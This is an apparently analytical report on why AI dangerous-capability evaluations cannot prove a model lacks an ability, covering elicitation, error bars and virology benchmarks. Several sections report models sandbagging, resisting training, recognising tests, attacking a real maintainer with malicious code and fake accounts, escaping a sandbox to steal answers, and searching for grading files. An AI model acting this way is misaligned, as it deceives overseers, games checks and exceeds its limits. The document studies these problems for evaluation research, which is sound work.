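The last sentence in the Heron report relies on a value judgment that *the benefits of release justify this much risk to other people*. Researchers could estimate the risk, and events might show that their estimate was poor, but no observation could show that the risk was unacceptable. Even after an attack, the developer could reply that the chance had been small and worth taking. Two people could therefore agree on every number in the report and still disagree about releasing the model. Goemans and colleagues call setting the acceptable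 level of risk a normative exercise and leave it out of their template.

### Why "cannot" is harder to prove than "can"

Heron's developer would have found it easier to show that the model was good at virology. According to Harding and Sharadin, when people in the field say a model "can" do a task, they usually mean that it reliably succeeds under some set of conditions, including the prompt, the tools and the settings. A tester can prove this by finding one such set, but to prove that the model cannot do the task, the tester has to show that it would fail under every set, and there is no end to the prompts and tools that someone might try.

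*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) reports that GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the flaws of one type in a hacking benchmark. When other researchers gave the model better tools and a better way of working, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them with repeated attempts. The original score was accurate for its conditions, but a reader would have been wrong to conclude from it that the model couldn't exploit these flaws.

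Even under fixed conditions, repeated failures don't prove that a model can't do a task. If a model fails 100 independent attempts in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. An attacker who made 200 attempts at that rate would expect about six successes, which may be enough if the task has to work only once.

One success proves that a model can succeed at least once, but "can" usually means more than that. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model that picks every word fragment at random. Given enough tries, it would produce a correct answer to anything, but nobody would call it capable. A model may also have memorised the answers, as GPT-4 had largely done with one standard set of questions about cause and effect. Harding and Sharadin's definition therefore adds that the model's output must be best explained as an attempt at the task. Testers can deal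 with both problems with a limited amount of work, by using new questions and looking for repeated success, but they have no comparable way to finish checking a claim that a model cannot do something.

The sentence about biological weapons is harder to check because it is a negative claim. If a developer reports that its model solved a dangerous task, outsiders with access can ask to see it happen again, but they can only test a report that the model is harmless by continuing to look for a counterexample.

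### Rule-out tests

Developers who want to support a "cannot" claim often use a rule-out test, a task that should be easier than the dangerous one. They reason that if Heron could guide a novice through making a pathogen, it could also answer at least 50 of the 100 questions. Heron answered 45, so they conclude that it can't guide the novice. A score of 60 would not have shown whether it could, because a model might know a great deal about virology and still be a poor guide in the laboratory.

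The logic is valid, but the premises are hard to establish. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) explains that passing the easier task has to be *necessary* for the dangerous one. If a novice could get past failed experiments another way, perhaps by asking a trained friend, Heron might be dangerous without passing the easier task. The developer must also have considered every important route to harm and drawn out the model's full ability. "Heron cannot score 50" is also a claim about what Heron cannot do, though a much narrower one than "Heron cannot help make a weapon".

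A wide margin makes these assumptions safer. *Safety Cases* (2024) gives the example of GPT-2, an early language model that is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Since later tools can make a model more dangerous, developers have to show a large margin before anyone should rely on its inability to cause one. A score of 4 would leave Heron's developer plenty of room for error, but 45 leaves almost none. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) likewise answers doubts about negative results by treating scores as lower bounds and keeping conservative margins.

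*The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, makes the case for these tests by comparing them with other kinds of evidence. It ranks four kinds from weakest to strongest: arguments from first principles, tests of the model, trials in which people do real laboratory work, and actual attacks or near misses. Arguments cost little but don't convince sceptics. A large laboratory trial can cost millions of dollars, and new models appear faster than anyone can repeat it. Creating a benchmark costs tens or hundreds of thousands, and running it on each new model costs much less. If a model still does badly after testers have made a serious effort to draw out its knowledge, there is more reason to think it poses no corresponding danger.

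That seems right, because a developer that has watched its model fail at relevant tasks knows more than one that has only reasoned about what language models can do. But SecureBio claims increased confidence, not proof. It says that a rule-out is only as good as the effort to elicit the model's abilities, that the link between scores and real harm is poorly understood, and that wrongly declaring a model safe does far more harm than a false alarm.

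Rule-out tests also stop being useful as models improve. Once a model passes one, the developer has to find a harder test or decide that the model may have reached the threshold.

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind their tests, with outside experts reviewing the result. Heron's developer would have to write something like "we assume that a novice cannot succeed without help on problems of this kind." That could turn an unqualified claim about weapons into a conditional one, and virologists could examine its conditions separately.

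## Can a test miss an ability that the model has?

Heron's developer would also have to declare its assumption that 45 correct answers were the best Heron could do. That assumption could be wrong, because the testers may not have tried hard enough to get good answers out of the model, or the model may have held back. The score would still be an accurate record of the test, but someone else could get a higher score from the same model.

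*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) acknowledges that tests can't yet show that a model lacks a given harmful ability. It also says the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower limit on the worst a model could do, so most evaluations tend to underestimate the danger.

### How effort raises a score

Elicitation is the work testers do to get a model to show its full ability. The easiest method is to write a better prompt. A model may have the knowledge to explain a failed experiment but still lose the mark because it gave general advice when the question required one specific cause. A clearer instruction or a worked example can fix that. Testers can also provide tools for tasks the model does badly alone, such as looking up a protocol or running a calculation. They often add a scaffold, a program that lets the model plan, act, read the result and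 act again.

Repeated attempts help because a model's answers vary from one run to the next. If Heron gets a question right one time in ten, it has about a 65% chance of getting it right at least once in ten independent tries. Longer reasoning helps because the model can check its work and abandon a bad approach. Testers usually limit the length of this reasoning, which they measure in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

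Further training changes the model itself. In fine-tuning, testers train a finished model on extra examples, such as correct answers to similar questions. In reinforcement learning, they let the model attempt tasks and reward the attempts that succeed. Either method can bring out abilities that prompts leave hidden. Training can also stop the model from refusing dangerous questions, since refusals lower its score even if it could answer correctly.

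None of this costs much compared with building a model. In *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (2023), Davidson and colleagues estimated that most of the techniques they surveyed raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Their examples are old, but users still invent better techniques after a developer has finished its tests.

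### Measured gaps

The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test drew out of a model and what a more determined user could draw out. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI abilities, cites 2024 work by METR, a nonprofit that tests how well models work on their own. METR found that on some tasks, changing the elicitation made a much larger difference than changing the model version.

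Newer figures come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models on up to 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks. Each model attempted every task ten times, with a large token budget and up to 999 answers allowed per run. In half of the runs, the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct. The table gives the average gains in percentage points, first over the usual token budget and then over the model's first answer.

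| Benchmark | Gain from a larger token budget | Gain from repeated answers |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 11.7 (1 million to 10 million tokens) | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 11.9 (64,000 to 5 million) | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a computer's command line) | 1.3 (7.3 million to 10 million) | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 0.3 (16 million to 30 million) | 14.4 |
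| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 0.3, on the benchmark's own scale (16,000 to 10 million) | 14.2 |

The two columns come from the same runs, so the gains overlap and can't be added together. They also vary widely. The 11.7-point gain on FrontierMath amounts to between one and two problems, because the team used only 12, and some models gained far more than others. On HealthBench, a budget more than 600 times larger added almost nothing, while letting models revise their answers made a clear difference. A tester who gets no benefit from one kind of effort therefore can't assume that other kinds won't help.

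Feedback also mattered on some benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models answer repeatedly added 25.2 points when they were told whether they were right, and 9.3 when they weren't. The team counted a run as a success if any answer in it was correct, even if the model later changed its mind. These conditions fit some dangers better than others. A hacker often finds out quickly whether a break-in worked and can let the model try again. A novice trying to grow a virus may wait days for a result and then not know what went wrong. How much effort a test should include depends partly on which attacker the developer has in mind.

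The hacking results give the strongest reason to doubt a finding that a model "cannot" do something. McFadyen and colleagues reused AISI's data on 71 capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. All ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. In a longer simulated attack with 32 steps, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The oldest model had levelled off, apparently because it could get no further. The newest, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, had levelled off after completing most of the steps. For the models that were still improving, the scores don't show how much they could have done if AISI had let them continue.

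Newer models generally gained more from large budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while later ones mostly kept improving. A developer that keeps the same modest budget from one model to the next may therefore underestimate each new model by more than the last. The team deliberately used simple, general methods and did not try to get the most out of each model, so a specialist could probably widen these gaps.

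Outsiders don't need much money to put in that effort. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, opened two hacking competitions to anyone who wanted to enter an AI system. AI teams finished in the top 5% of 400 teams in one and the top 10% of 8,000 teams in the other. Their prizes totaled $7,500. These results suggest that a company could cheaply find out what strangers can do with its model before it publishes a conclusion, although a ranking against people doesn't directly measure the elicitation gap.

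### What a margin or a stated budget can fix

Developers can allow for weak elicitation by leaving a safety margin, which means treating a model as dangerous well before its measured score reaches the dangerous level. Heron's developer has a margin of only five points. Letting a model answer repeatedly was enough to add between 6 and 17 points on the benchmarks in the table. If the gain on Heron's virology questions were similar, a few more tries would raise its score above the dangerous level.

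Margins are the most practical answer because they don't require anyone to find the best possible prompt. Someone still has to decide how large the margin should be, and the obvious basis is the gaps that earlier models showed. That margin will be too small if newer models gain more from extra effort. The average gap is also a poor guide, because a margin has to cover the largest likely gap, and the gaps in McFadyen and colleagues' study varied widely between models. But a very large margin would put expensive safeguards on models that don't need them.

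The other remedy is to report how much effort went into the test. McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators give a score at many token budgets, together with the number of attempts, the feedback and the other rules of the test. "Heron scored 45 with 100,000 tokens per question and 52 with a million, and was still improving" is much more useful than "Heron scored 45", because it shows that the testers had not found the limit. *Frontier Lag* says that a claim about ability that leaves out the elicitation is really a claim about a test configuration.

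But a curve can flatten before the model reaches its limit, because of a cap on the number of steps or a scaffold that loses track of earlier work. The curve also doesn't cover techniques that nobody has invented yet. And a developer that publishes the whole curve still has to choose which point to compare with the threshold, since scores at low budgets are more relevant to a lone criminal and scores at high budgets to a well-funded group.

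### Do models underperform on purpose?

Extra attempts and longer reasoning help only if the model is trying. A model is sandbagging when it deliberately underperforms on a test. It might do this because it has worked out that a high score would lead to tighter restrictions or retraining. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that the same pattern could arise by accident, for example when a developer tries to erase dangerous knowledge but only teaches the model not to show it. A dishonest developer could also train a model to fail the tests.

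Models can sandbag, or deliberately underperform on tests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers two years of research on more than 30 advanced systems. According to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of that report, some models underperformed when prompted to, but the institute had no evidence of models attempting it spontaneously. That is reassuring, though the finding is a year old and more capable models have come out since. The institute could also have missed spontaneous sandbagging, because successful sandbagging would leave little evidence.

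Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, studied how a model could stop reinforcement learning from bringing out an ability. This training works only if the model sometimes tries the actions that earn a reward, so a model could block it by avoiding those actions. The researchers found that leading models sometimes reasoned explicitly about doing this when they had enough information about their training, and more often when they picked up that information from their surroundings than when the instructions supplied it. The researchers concluded that the models could already do the reasoning but mostly lacked a tendency to act on it.

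Researchers can make a model deliberately underperform on a test, but so far nobody has shown that this has distorted a developer's published result. A developer therefore has good reason to check for deliberate underperformance, but little reason to assume that it has occurred.

### Can models tell that they are in a test?

To deliberately fail tests and nothing else, a model would first need test awareness, which is the recognition that someone is testing it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes the ability to tell tests from ordinary use in what it calls growing experimental evidence of deceptive capabilities.

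The simplest way to measure test awareness is to look for remarks about being tested in what a model writes while it works. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic found such remarks in roughly 9% of transcripts from one evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that leading models very rarely mentioned being in a test, and treats that rate as a lower limit on how often they noticed.

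Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work in which Anthropic found internal signs of test recognition on about 26% of the problems in a well-known programming benchmark, but in fewer than 1% of conversations with real users. The 26% and the 9% come from different tests, so their difference doesn't measure how often a model recognizes a test without saying so. The lower rate in real conversations does suggest that the internal signs track something about tests.

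The rates seem to be rising. In Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit showed internal signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. For three earlier models, the figures were between 32% and 36%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The objection seems fair, because a reader who knows only that awareness affected choices in 43% of transcripts can't tell whether to adjust the other results up or down.

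Experiments have produced different results on how test awareness changes a model's behavior. In work by OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research, models took more covert actions when researchers removed reasoning about being in a test, and fewer when they inserted it. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites other experiments in which the size and direction of the effect varied between models. In one study of openly available reasoning models, adding or removing such reasoning had at most a small effect on the answers. Because the results vary, evaluators can't correct a test result by subtracting a standard amount for test awareness.

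Most of this research measures how well a model behaves, not how much it can do. A model that recognises a virology test has no obvious reason to answer badly, and if it has learned that tests reward high scores, it may try harder or even cheat. Test awareness makes an ability look smaller only if the model also has some tendency to hide that ability. The research on behaviour is still relevant to the state laws, because they also cover models that evade control or carry out cyberattacks on their own, and assessing those dangers requires a developer to predict what the model would do as well as what it could do.

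#### The July 2026 incident

AISI faced this difficulty after one of its tests went wrong. During a hacking evaluation in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). The attempt caused no real-world harm. The model had reasoned that the maintainer was a simulated character in the exercise.

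In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then built 100 simulated hacking exercises to see how often models would attack someone outside the exercise. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to such a target in 60% of runs. Two later Anthropic models, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, did so in 0.3% and 0% of runs, which appears to be a large improvement.

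The investigators declined to conclude that the later models were safer. Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs that its conduct might be under test, and the later models raised that possibility much more often. The figures fit two explanations: the later models may have become safer, or they may have become better at recognising this kind of test. Mythos 5's 60% attack rate is also uncertain. When it did not complete an attack, its reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles, so the rate might have been higher in an easier setting. But a model that thinks its targets are imaginary may attack more readily than it would in real life.

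Another problem was that the output of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results from its tools were fabricated. The investigators kept the model's results from the 100 exercises, with a warning about how to interpret them, but left it out of their replays of the original incident because they could not be confident in the conclusions.

Asking a model what it would do can't replace observing what it does. In the replays, the investigators added more and more information showing that the maintainer was a real person. As they did, Mythos 5 increasingly agreed, when asked directly, that an attack would harm someone and was outside the exercise. But it kept attacking in every run they observed, even after 16 additions.

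#### When test behaviour reverses a conclusion

Vishwarupe and colleagues define the "evaluation differential" as the rate of a behaviour in test-like conditions minus its rate in conditions like ordinary use. In their example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs, and the developer promises a rate of no more than 10% in use. If other evidence puts the differential at about −20 percentage points, the rate in use is 5 − (−20), or about 25%. The developer's promise is then false, even though the test result was accurate and below the limit.

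They also prove that an average over test and non-test conditions can't reveal the difference. If half of the runs look like tests, a model that behaves well in every test and badly everywhere else has the same average as one that behaves well half the time in both conditions. An evaluator has to measure the two conditions separately and compare them, which requires building a setting that the model treats as ordinary use. This gets harder as models get better at detecting tests.

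### How well do auditors detect sandbagging?

Taylor and colleagues tested this at AISI with a game between two teams. The red team produced five models, two of them trained to underperform on certain tests unless the input contained a password. The other three performed normally but had odd behaviours, such as switching languages, that might make them look suspicious. The password let the organisers confirm that a model that scored poorly had the hidden ability. Greenblatt and colleagues had introduced such password-locked models in 2024.

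The blue team had to work out which models were underperforming and on which tests. It spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two underperformers and wrongly flagging all three of the other models. In a second phase, with another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly, slightly fewer than random guessing would get on average.

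Five models and one blue team are too few to give a reliable error rate, and the red team was trying to win. Models that underperformed because of their own reasoning might be easier to catch, since that reasoning might show up in what they write, or harder to catch if they adapted to the investigation. The game does show that competent auditors with generous access and weeks of working time can both miss sandbagging and see it where there is none. If a system card reports that the developer found no sandbagging, the reader needs to know how the developer looked for it.

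One way to check is to read the model's written reasoning. Jang and colleagues found that automated monitors could detect the simple kinds of resistance the researchers had trained into their models. But this method may be getting weaker. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are declining in AISI's tests, some faster than the institute had expected.

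### Fine-tuning as a check

More encouragingly, both underperforming models in the auditing game recovered their full performance after the blue team trained them on a single correct answer to a question from the test. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train a model on examples of the test task before measuring its ability. A developer that did this wouldn't have to decide whether the model had been hiding an ability.

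The training also raised the scores of some models that weren't hiding any ability, so it was better at restoring hidden abilities than at identifying which models had hidden them. If Heron went from 45 to 60 after fine-tuning, the developer might not know whether the training had uncovered an existing ability or added a new one. That may not matter much for a threshold determination. If users can download the model, they can usually fine-tune it too, so the higher score is the relevant one. If they can reach it only through the developer's service, and the service doesn't allow fine-tuning, the developer could more reasonably argue that the lower score reflects what users would get.

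In the game, the check worked only with examples from the same kind of test, and training on other tasks did not remove the underperformance. The tests had clear right answers, so a developer could write a correct example for each, which would be much harder for a long, open-ended project. Taylor and colleagues also warn that training may restore abilities more easily in password-locked models than in models that underperform strategically.

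Whether training reveals a hidden ability also depends on the kind of training. Developers have begun using reinforcement learning to estimate the most dangerous thing a model could do. In the earlier work on password-locked models, reinforcement learning mostly restored the hidden abilities. Jang and colleagues trained models to resist reinforcement learning, and their scores stayed low on biosecurity and AI research tasks, though they still did well on related tasks. Fine-tuning on harmless worked examples quickly restored the abilities.

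A developer that used both kinds of training, and monitored the model while doing so, would have a fairly strong answer to the charge of sandbagging. It would still be relying on experiments with models that researchers had built to underperform, because nobody has yet had a confirmed natural case to test the methods on. Safety margins work for weak elicitation because past results give some idea of how much further effort can improve performance. They don't work for sandbagging, because a model that hides an ability could hide any amount of it.

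### "Did not" and "cannot"

Suppose Heron's developer writes, "Heron cannot reliably troubleshoot virology experiments." Someone with a better scaffold could later prove that wrong, and so could a researcher who discovered that Heron had been sandbagging. If the developer instead writes, "Heron answered 45 of 100 questions correctly, with one attempt at each, no internet access and a limit of 100,000 tokens per question," neither discovery would make the statement false, because it reports only how Heron performed under those conditions.

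Vishwarupe and colleagues reach a similar result for positive claims. If a model did something in a test, the statement that it did so under those conditions remains sound even if the model is later shown to behave differently elsewhere. But the test doesn't show how often the model would do the same in ordinary use. The same applies to a report of a failure, provided the testers state what they tried.

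The description of the effort has to be specific enough for an outsider to check against the records, as in "after 200 hours of work by four people, including fine-tuning on 16 worked examples". "Despite extensive elicitation" includes a judgement, because two testers could disagree about what counts as extensive. The same applies to sandbagging. Nobody can currently establish with confidence that Heron did not sandbag, but testers can report the result that fine-tuning on worked examples raised its score from 45 to 47.

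Developers and regulators might object that such sentences don't answer the question people care about, which is whether an attacker could use Heron. Many people will also read "did not" as "cannot". A developer can reduce that risk by stating its conclusion in a second sentence, such as "We infer from this that Heron would be of little use to a novice." This doesn't make the conclusion easier to verify, but it lets readers distinguish the company's inference from the recorded result.

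## How much of a score comes from chance and from the design of the test?

Even a fully described result, such as "Heron answered 45 of 100 questions correctly, with one attempt at each," depends partly on luck. If the virologists had written a different 100 questions of the same kind, Heron might have got 41 or 52 right. The pass mark is 50, so luck alone could have reversed the finding. The test's designers also decided how to mark the answers and which human experts to compare the model with, and those choices can change a result more than luck does.

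### What 45 out of 100 can show

The usual measure of this luck is the standard error, which is roughly the typical distance between a model's score and its true rate. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to calculate it for AI tests. Miller treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger pool that the testers could have asked. The true rate is the share of that pool the model would get right.

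When each answer is either right or wrong, the standard error is the square root of *s*(1 − *s*)/*n*, where *s* is the score and *n* is the number of questions. For Heron that is √(0.45 × 0.55 / 100), or about five percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the score, so Heron's runs from about 35% to 55%. If testers repeated the test many times with new questions, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true rate.

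Heron's interval includes 50, so the test can't rule out a true rate at the pass mark. A model whose true rate was exactly 50% would score 45 or lower about 18% of the time, and would score below the pass mark about 46% of the time. The developer would need about 380 questions before a score of 45% ruled out a true rate of 50%. Or it could keep the 100 questions and treat the danger as ruled out only if the whole interval lay below 50, which would require a score of 40 or lower. The right rule depends on whether the developer or the public should get the benefit of the doubt, which is not a statistical question.

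### What 30 failures can show

The formula doesn't work when a model never succeeds. It gives a standard error of zero, as if 30 failures proved that the model would always fail.

If a model's true success rate is *p*, the chance that it fails 30 independent attempts in a row is (1 − *p*)^30. That chance is about 21% for a model that succeeds one time in 20, and about 4% for a model that succeeds one time in ten. It is 5% when *p* is about 9.5%, so a developer that has seen no successes in 30 attempts can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 10%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same limit, so lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 attempts with no successes.

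Few tests of long tasks are that large. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes two DNA-design tests with ten tasks each. Beam's developer ran each test three times, so each model made 30 attempts per test. If a model failed all 30, the 10% limit would hold only if the attempts were independent, but a model that misunderstands a task once will probably misunderstand it again. If the repeats added no information, the developer would have only ten observations, and the true success rate could be as high as 26%.

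The same caution applies when testers look for bad behaviour and find none. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that observing no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability across settings.

### Related questions and repeated runs

Independence also fails when several questions concern the same experiment. Suppose Heron's 100 questions cover 20 experiments, five questions on each, and Heron always gets all five right or all five wrong. The test then contains only 20 independent results, and the interval widens to between 23 and 67. Real tests fall between this extreme and full independence. Miller gives a formula that measures how far scores within a group rise and fall together. On three benchmarks, it produced standard errors 1.1, 1.9 and 3 times as large as the simple formula did. Biology tests can have this problem too. World-Class Biology, a test of rare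 specialist knowledge, has 96 questions in 46 groups.

Models also give different answers from run to run. An interval from a single run already includes this noise, and averaging several runs removes some of it. In one of Miller's examples, where the questions range evenly from impossible to certain, a second run cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third. Even unlimited runs would cut it by only two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. On those assumptions, unlimited runs would narrow Heron's interval only to about 39 to 51, which still includes the pass mark. Miller also warns that counting repeated answers as answers to new questions makes the interval too narrow.

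Some published margins of error appear to leave out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the 322 questions of its Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), with at least ten runs, and reported a score of 52.0% ± 0.3%. A margin that small almost certainly covers only the variation between runs. It can be correct for the model's score on this test, but a claim that GPT-5.5 can solve about half of all problems like these should have a margin of several points, because the 322 questions are then only a sample from a larger pool.

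Small tests are also poor at ranking models. Miller calculates that a test needs about 1,000 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference between two models. Beam scored 61% on a 100-question test about dangerous human pathogens, the highest of 13 models, but the top five were within one point of each other. A different set of 100 questions could easily have changed their order.

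### The Virology Capabilities Test

The VCT tests troubleshooting of laboratory work with viruses. It focuses on methods that an attacker could also use, but leaves out openly hazardous material. In the multiple-choice version, each question has four to ten statements, and the model must select all the correct ones and no others.

When the test appeared in 2025, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and did better than 94% of the virologists (*Reasoning4Sciences*, 2026). Leading models now score above 50%, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 and the Beam report.

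| Model | Version of the test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (2025) | Original, 322 questions | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.5, pre-release (April 2026) | SecureBio's run, 322 questions | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | SecureBio's run | About 54% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) | Anthropic's updated version, with images | 58% |
| Beam (November 2026) | Revised test, 107 text-only questions | 52% |
| GLM-5.2, an open-weight model | Revised test, 107 text-only questions | 56.4% |

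These scores are not fully comparable. Beam's developer left out 172 of the revised test's 279 questions because they need images, and the experts' score on the remaining questions was 21.1%. Software changes can also affect scores. When Anthropic updated its version of the test so that newer models could use their reasoning settings, Claude Opus 5 fell from 59% to 55% and Claude Mythos 5 rose from 56% to 59%. Anthropic doesn't regard these differences as meaningful, which is reasonable for a test with a few hundred questions. But with a pass mark of 57%, the update would have changed whether each model passed.

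### Choices that move a result across a line

The developer first has to choose a test. Beam scored 61% on the pathogen test, 52% on the VCT, 48.5% on a test of general molecular biology and 37.9% on World-Class Biology. With Heron's pass mark of 50%, Beam would have passed the first two and failed the others. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, argue that the VCT is much more informative than two other common tests because it targets practical knowledge that people rarely write down. They think one of those two reads like a science quiz. In the other, models have to find errors that the test's designers put into published protocols, although a real attacker could look up the correct version.

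#### Marking

The VCT gives no partial credit, which has a large effect on scores. Suppose a question has eight statements, and a model judges each one correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others. It would get the whole question right only 43% of the time. An expert who judges 83% of the statements correctly would get about 22% of the questions right. On these assumptions, the experts' average of 22% reflects fairly good knowledge, and o3's large lead over them comes from a difference of about seven percentage points on individual statements.

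Small technical faults can also lower a score. Some models in the Beam comparison copied a dollar sign from the instructions into their answers, and the marking software treated those answers as missing. The developer noticed and removed the sign before marking.

A score also depends on what testers decide to count, so the same attempts can produce several accurate scores. On one of the DNA-design tests, Beam made 30 attempts, three at each of ten tasks. It succeeded in 23 of the 28 attempts it finished, or 82%. The other two ran out of time, and counting them as failures lowers the score to 77%. Beam solved every task at least once, so counting tasks solved instead of successful attempts gives a score of 100%.

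#### Wrong answers and leaked questions

An error in the answer key is especially harmful under all-or-nothing marking, because a model that judges every statement correctly loses the whole question if the key is wrong about one of them. If the key were wrong for a tenth of the questions, a virologist who answered everything correctly would score 90%. In a rule-out test, such errors make a capable model look weaker and therefore safer. Anthropic acknowledges a related fault in its automated test of DNA design, whose marking may reject some approaches that would work and accept some that would not. The company plans to stop using the test.

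Leaked questions usually push a score up. If Heron's true rate were 40%, but it had memorised ten of the 100 answers during training, it would score about 46%. A developer can look for leaks by writing new questions of the same difficulty and checking whether the model scores lower on them. The VCT's questions were meant to have answers that nobody could find online, but that protects the test only while the questions themselves stay out of training data.

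#### Graders

Software can mark multiple-choice answers, but written answers require judgment. For World-Class Biology, Beam's developer used a jury of three AI models, which decided by majority vote whether each answer met an expert's marking guide. All three were also among the 13 models being compared. Nothing in the results shows that they favoured their own answers, but a reader would want to know how often the jury agreed with human experts.

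Human graders can disagree even more. When chemistry experts judged how much Claude Mythos 5.1 helped them plan an attack, two found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0 out of 4. With so few graders, an average depends heavily on which experts the developer happened to recruit.

#### Experts and pass marks

Whether a model scores "better than experts" depends partly on how the experts took the test. According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which used tests in this format, experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could consult anything except AI models and colleagues. In a laboratory, an expert could ask a colleague and spend a day on the problem, so these scores probably understate what experts can do at work. Experts also answered only selected questions, and the one expert who outscored GPT-5.5 on World-Class Biology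 had answered only two.

The result also depends on which expert score the developer chooses as the standard. In 2025, o3 scored far above the average expert on the VCT, but 6% of the experts did at least as well. No OpenAI model outscored all of them until GPT-5.5 did in April 2026. A developer that used the average score as its pass mark would have reported a pass about a year earlier than one that used the best score.

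Anthropic uses the average, 22.1%, as the point at which a VCT score becomes notable. On two longer virology tasks its cutoff is 80%, and Mythos 5.1 scored 81% and 87%. The first score would have missed a cutoff of 85%, and no calculation shows that 80% is the right number. Ho and Berg complain that developers often don't explain their cutoffs. They cite a trial for Claude Opus 4 in which the level of concern was five times a baseline of 25%, or 125%. That makes sense only if scores can exceed 100%, and Anthropic's system card didn't give the range of possible scores.

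### When every model passes

Researchers call a test saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer separate them. The VCT isn't saturated, since the leading models still miss more than 40% of the questions. Some of those misses may come from disputed answer keys, but no one can tell from the score alone whether a missed question was hard or faulty.

But the VCT stopped being useful as a rule-out test much earlier. If the pass mark is the average expert's score, a developer could no longer use the test to show that a model like o3 was harmless once that model had scored twice as high. Other tests have also lost this use. In June 2025 Ho and Berg found that most public biology tests had saturated, though the VCT had not. A year later, SecureBio reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had outscored every human expert on all four of its knowledge tests, including World-Class Biology,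 which covers knowledge only a handful of specialists have. On the pathogen test, all 13 models in the Beam comparison beat the expert standard, with scores from 48.3% to 61%. Anyone can download these 13 models, so the problem isn't confined to those of a few secretive companies.

Passing the tests doesn't show that a model is dangerous, but Ho and Berg thought Anthropic had good reason to strengthen its safeguards for Claude Opus 4, because the tests no longer ruled out the danger.

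A developer could raise the pass mark from the average expert to the best one, and then to 80%. But it needs a reason for the new mark other than the latest model's score, or the mark will move ahead of each model. Using a harder test is usually better than raising the mark, and some hard hacking tests remain. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's model solved 20 of 22 challenges in one set at least once, but none of the hardest challenges in another set, which uses real software and hardware. Those failures are still informative, though how much they rule out depends on the number of challenges and attempts.

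### When a model cheats

A model can also get a high score without having the ability the test measures. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal hacking evaluation had escaped from their isolated test environment. According to CSIS, the models broke into systems at another AI company, Hugging Face, and obtained solutions that helped them cheat.

The scores from such a run are weak evidence of whether the models could have solved the exercises as set. But the break-in was strong evidence of hacking ability, probably stronger than an honest pass would have been. A developer that deleted the run as invalid would lose its most important finding. If a model had found the answers to a virology test in the same way, the score would not measure its knowledge of virology.

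Attempts to cheat don't always succeed. Beam's developer read the records of its DNA-design tests and found that several models had speculated about how the marking worked. Beam and another model, Inkling 1T, searched the test environment the most, and Beam looked for files that might contain expected answers, but none of the searches found anything that would have helped. GLM-5.2 solved every task while paying almost no attention to the marking, so the top score didn't require cheating.

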